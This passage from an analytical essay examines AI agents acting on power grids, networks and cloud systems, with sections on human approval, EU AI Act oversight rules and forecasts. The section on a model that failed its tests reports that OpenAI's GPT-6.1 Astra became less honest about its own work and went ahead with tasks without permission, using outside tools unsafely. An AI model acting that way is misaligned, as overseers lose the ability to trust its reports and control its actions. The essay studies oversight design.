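Many companies will also run agents built on the same few models. Suppose 200 companies each have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are unrelated, there will be one about every five days across the group. If they all come from a single flaw in a shared model, there may be none for years and then 200 on the same day. The average loss per company is the same, but the shared failure could overwhelm the vendors, repair crews and backup suppliers that the companies all rely on, a risk that no company's own comparison of costs would include.

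One advantage of agents is that they can explain a proposal and cite the measurements behind it, which helps if the reviewer can check them. According to Khuhro, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed grid agents that test a recommendation with conventional power-flow software and rerun the contingency analysis, which simulates the failure of a line or generator. The reviewer can then rely on a physical model instead of the agent's account.

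Companies can also test an agent on past incidents, as researchers did with NetPilot, but they can cover many more kinds of incident and repeat all the tests when the underlying model changes. Speakers on the grid panel that Khuhro describes recommended validating each use and region separately, because good results in one may not carry over to another.

### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported the decision in The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

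The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

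Both faults matter for agents with write access. An engineer who reviews an agent's proposals, or watches it work, relies partly on its reports. A company that lets an agent decide when to ask for permission relies on it to ask. Anthropic considers stopping to ask an important safety mechanism, and The Decoder reports that Claude Code does so on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The OpenAI case shows that a new model can be worse at this kind of restraint than the previous one, even if it is better at the work. A company should therefore enforce permissions outside the agent and repeat its tests before putting a new model into an agent that acts alone.

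The decision also suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always determine the outcome, since OpenAI had a date in mind and a more capable product to sell. But Zeff called it a rare case, and it concerned the release of a model rather than the permissions of an agent already in use. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Test results seem able to delay giving agents more authority, and to change which model gets it, but one case can't show that they would stop the trend toward more authority.

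### Where software advises and people still decide

Transmission control rooms probably offer the best example of software that has stayed advisory. They manage the high-voltage lines that carry electricity between regions, where a mistake can spread much further than on a local feeder. Operators there have long used software that simulates failures and warns of overloads. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes newer machine-learning tools similarly, as decision support that gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations". According to Khuhro, the Electric Power Research Institute's plan for future control rooms extends AI to sensing, deciding and acting, but keeps a human in the loop and preserves manual control.

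The possible harm can't be the whole explanation, because transmission grids also contain closed loops. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval. Engineers accept this because people would be too slow and the relay has one narrow function. Operators handle the rest, including unfamiliar combinations of faults for which nobody has a good track record.

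Access rules are another reason. CIP-004, a standard from the North American grid reliability body NERC, covers background checks and training for people with access to critical control systems. Some people in the industry have suggested changing it so that AI agents could qualify. A writer on Energy Central, a power industry website, strongly opposes this, arguing that nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. Nobody can fully audit a human operator either, but a utility can question and retrain one. A model's mistakes can also repeat at every utility that uses it, unlike an operator's.

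A company may also keep an approval step for a long time so that somebody is accountable, even if the approver rarely catches a mistake. The nine agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for the safety of physical equipment, and they advise operators to define roles clearly, partly to avoid disputes over liability after an incident.

The table compares control rooms with other cases where people still decide.

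| Decision | What seems to keep people in charge | Would a more reliable agent change this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching transmission lines | Widespread harm, unfamiliar situations and access rules | Only partly, because the rules would have to change too |
| Approving planned grid outages | Review adds little harmful delay | It would save labour, but there is no hurry |
| Choosing settings for a new radio carrier | The work is planned, and a wrong setting can persist | Probably, once errors are rare enough |
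| Rearranging feeders in Chattanooga | The program would conflict with automatic protection | No, unless engineers coordinate the two systems |
| Tuning existing radio cells | Engineers have little data on settings they never try | Yes, if the operator runs careful trials |

Some of these reasons may not last. Marc Spieler of NVIDIA told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that humans will remain in the loop "for now". NVIDIA sells the chips that AI runs on, so its staff have reason to expect wider use. But the table supports the words "for now", because some of the obstacles in it depend on how well the software performs.

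### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An agent that helps prevent dangerous overloads on a power grid might qualify, but one that adjusts an office's cooling to save energy probably wouldn't.

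The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

These requirements don't mean that a person must approve each action. The law sets a further condition before anyone may act or make a decision only for certain biometric identification systems, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A closed loop on a power grid could therefore comply if trained staff can understand it, override it and stop it safely. Stopping safely may be the hardest requirement to meet when an agent is halfway through a repair.

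These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

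The nine agencies recommend more caution than Article 14 requires, but their advice isn't law. They recommend limiting AI's active control of physical infrastructure without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such infrastructure. They also note that some local controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads. These models, like the protective relays, have a narrow job. The agencies are most cautious about language models, the kind of AI that AI agents use, which they describe as typically used on office networks with data exported from the plant.

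### Should the law require approval?

Lawmakers could go further and require human approval for agents' actions in important systems. The main argument is that a company doesn't bear all the losses when its agent fails, so it may drop approval when its customers would want to keep it. A legal requirement would also guard against the gradual drift that Rasmussen and Vaughan described, since managers couldn't relax the rule whenever work piled up. Human approval would give some protection against a flaw that many companies' agents share, if the reviewers don't all make the same mistake. The nine agencies add that involving people keeps them trained for emergencies.

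According to The Decoder, Anthropic's researchers argue that requiring approval of every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer, and they prefer wider monitoring of agents in use. Anthropic sells agents, and the requirement would make its products less convenient, but the experiments on catch rates support much of its objection. A law would be no better than a company at making reviewers pay attention.

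This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one against requiring it for a few dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take about 28 hours. If 0.8 percent are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each of those 80 and still finish in under seven hours.

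A narrower law would need a good definition of a dangerous action. If it covered only large changes, an agent could still make a thousand small deletions that together do as much damage as a large one. Lawmakers would have to count related actions together or require a limit on their total. They could also require companies to use harmless test proposals to measure how often reviewers catch bad ones, so that having someone click "approve" wouldn't be enough to comply.

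The better rule would probably require human approval for irreversible actions and for changes that could affect many people, and let companies use tested limits and automatic checks for the rest. The case for requiring approval is weakest where delay does serious harm. There, a narrow automatic response that engineers have tested in advance, like that of a protective relay, is likely to be safer than a tired approver or an unrestricted agent.

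### Four predictions

The argument from history applies best to small, frequent, reversible actions that an agent picks from a list. It applies much less to agents that write their own commands, or to rare decisions with large consequences. The probabilities below are rough judgements.

1. By the end of 2027, AWS will let customers allow its operations agent to make at least one kind of infrastructure change without approval each time (about 80 percent likely). Microsoft already offers this, and AWS is building tools to enforce limits on agents automatically.

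2. At the end of 2027, neither AWS's nor Microsoft's operations agent will delete a customer's cloud resources without a person's approval under its default settings (about 90 percent). Both currently refuse to delete resources even with approval, and allowing it would save little labour compared with the damage a mistake could do.

3. If a large cloud or network company reports before the end of 2027 that an AI agent's unapproved change caused an outage, it will announce a fix or tighter limits, but not a permanent return to approval for all of the agent's changes (about 80 percent). Companies responded to most of the older outages in this way.

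4. By the end of 2028, no organization that coordinates the reliability of the North American transmission grid will have publicly reported letting a language-model agent switch lines or change generators' output without an operator's approval (about 90 percent). Even one such report about normal operation, rather than a simulation or a test, would prove this wrong. It would also suggest that the access rules and the fear of widespread harm are weaker barriers than they now seem.
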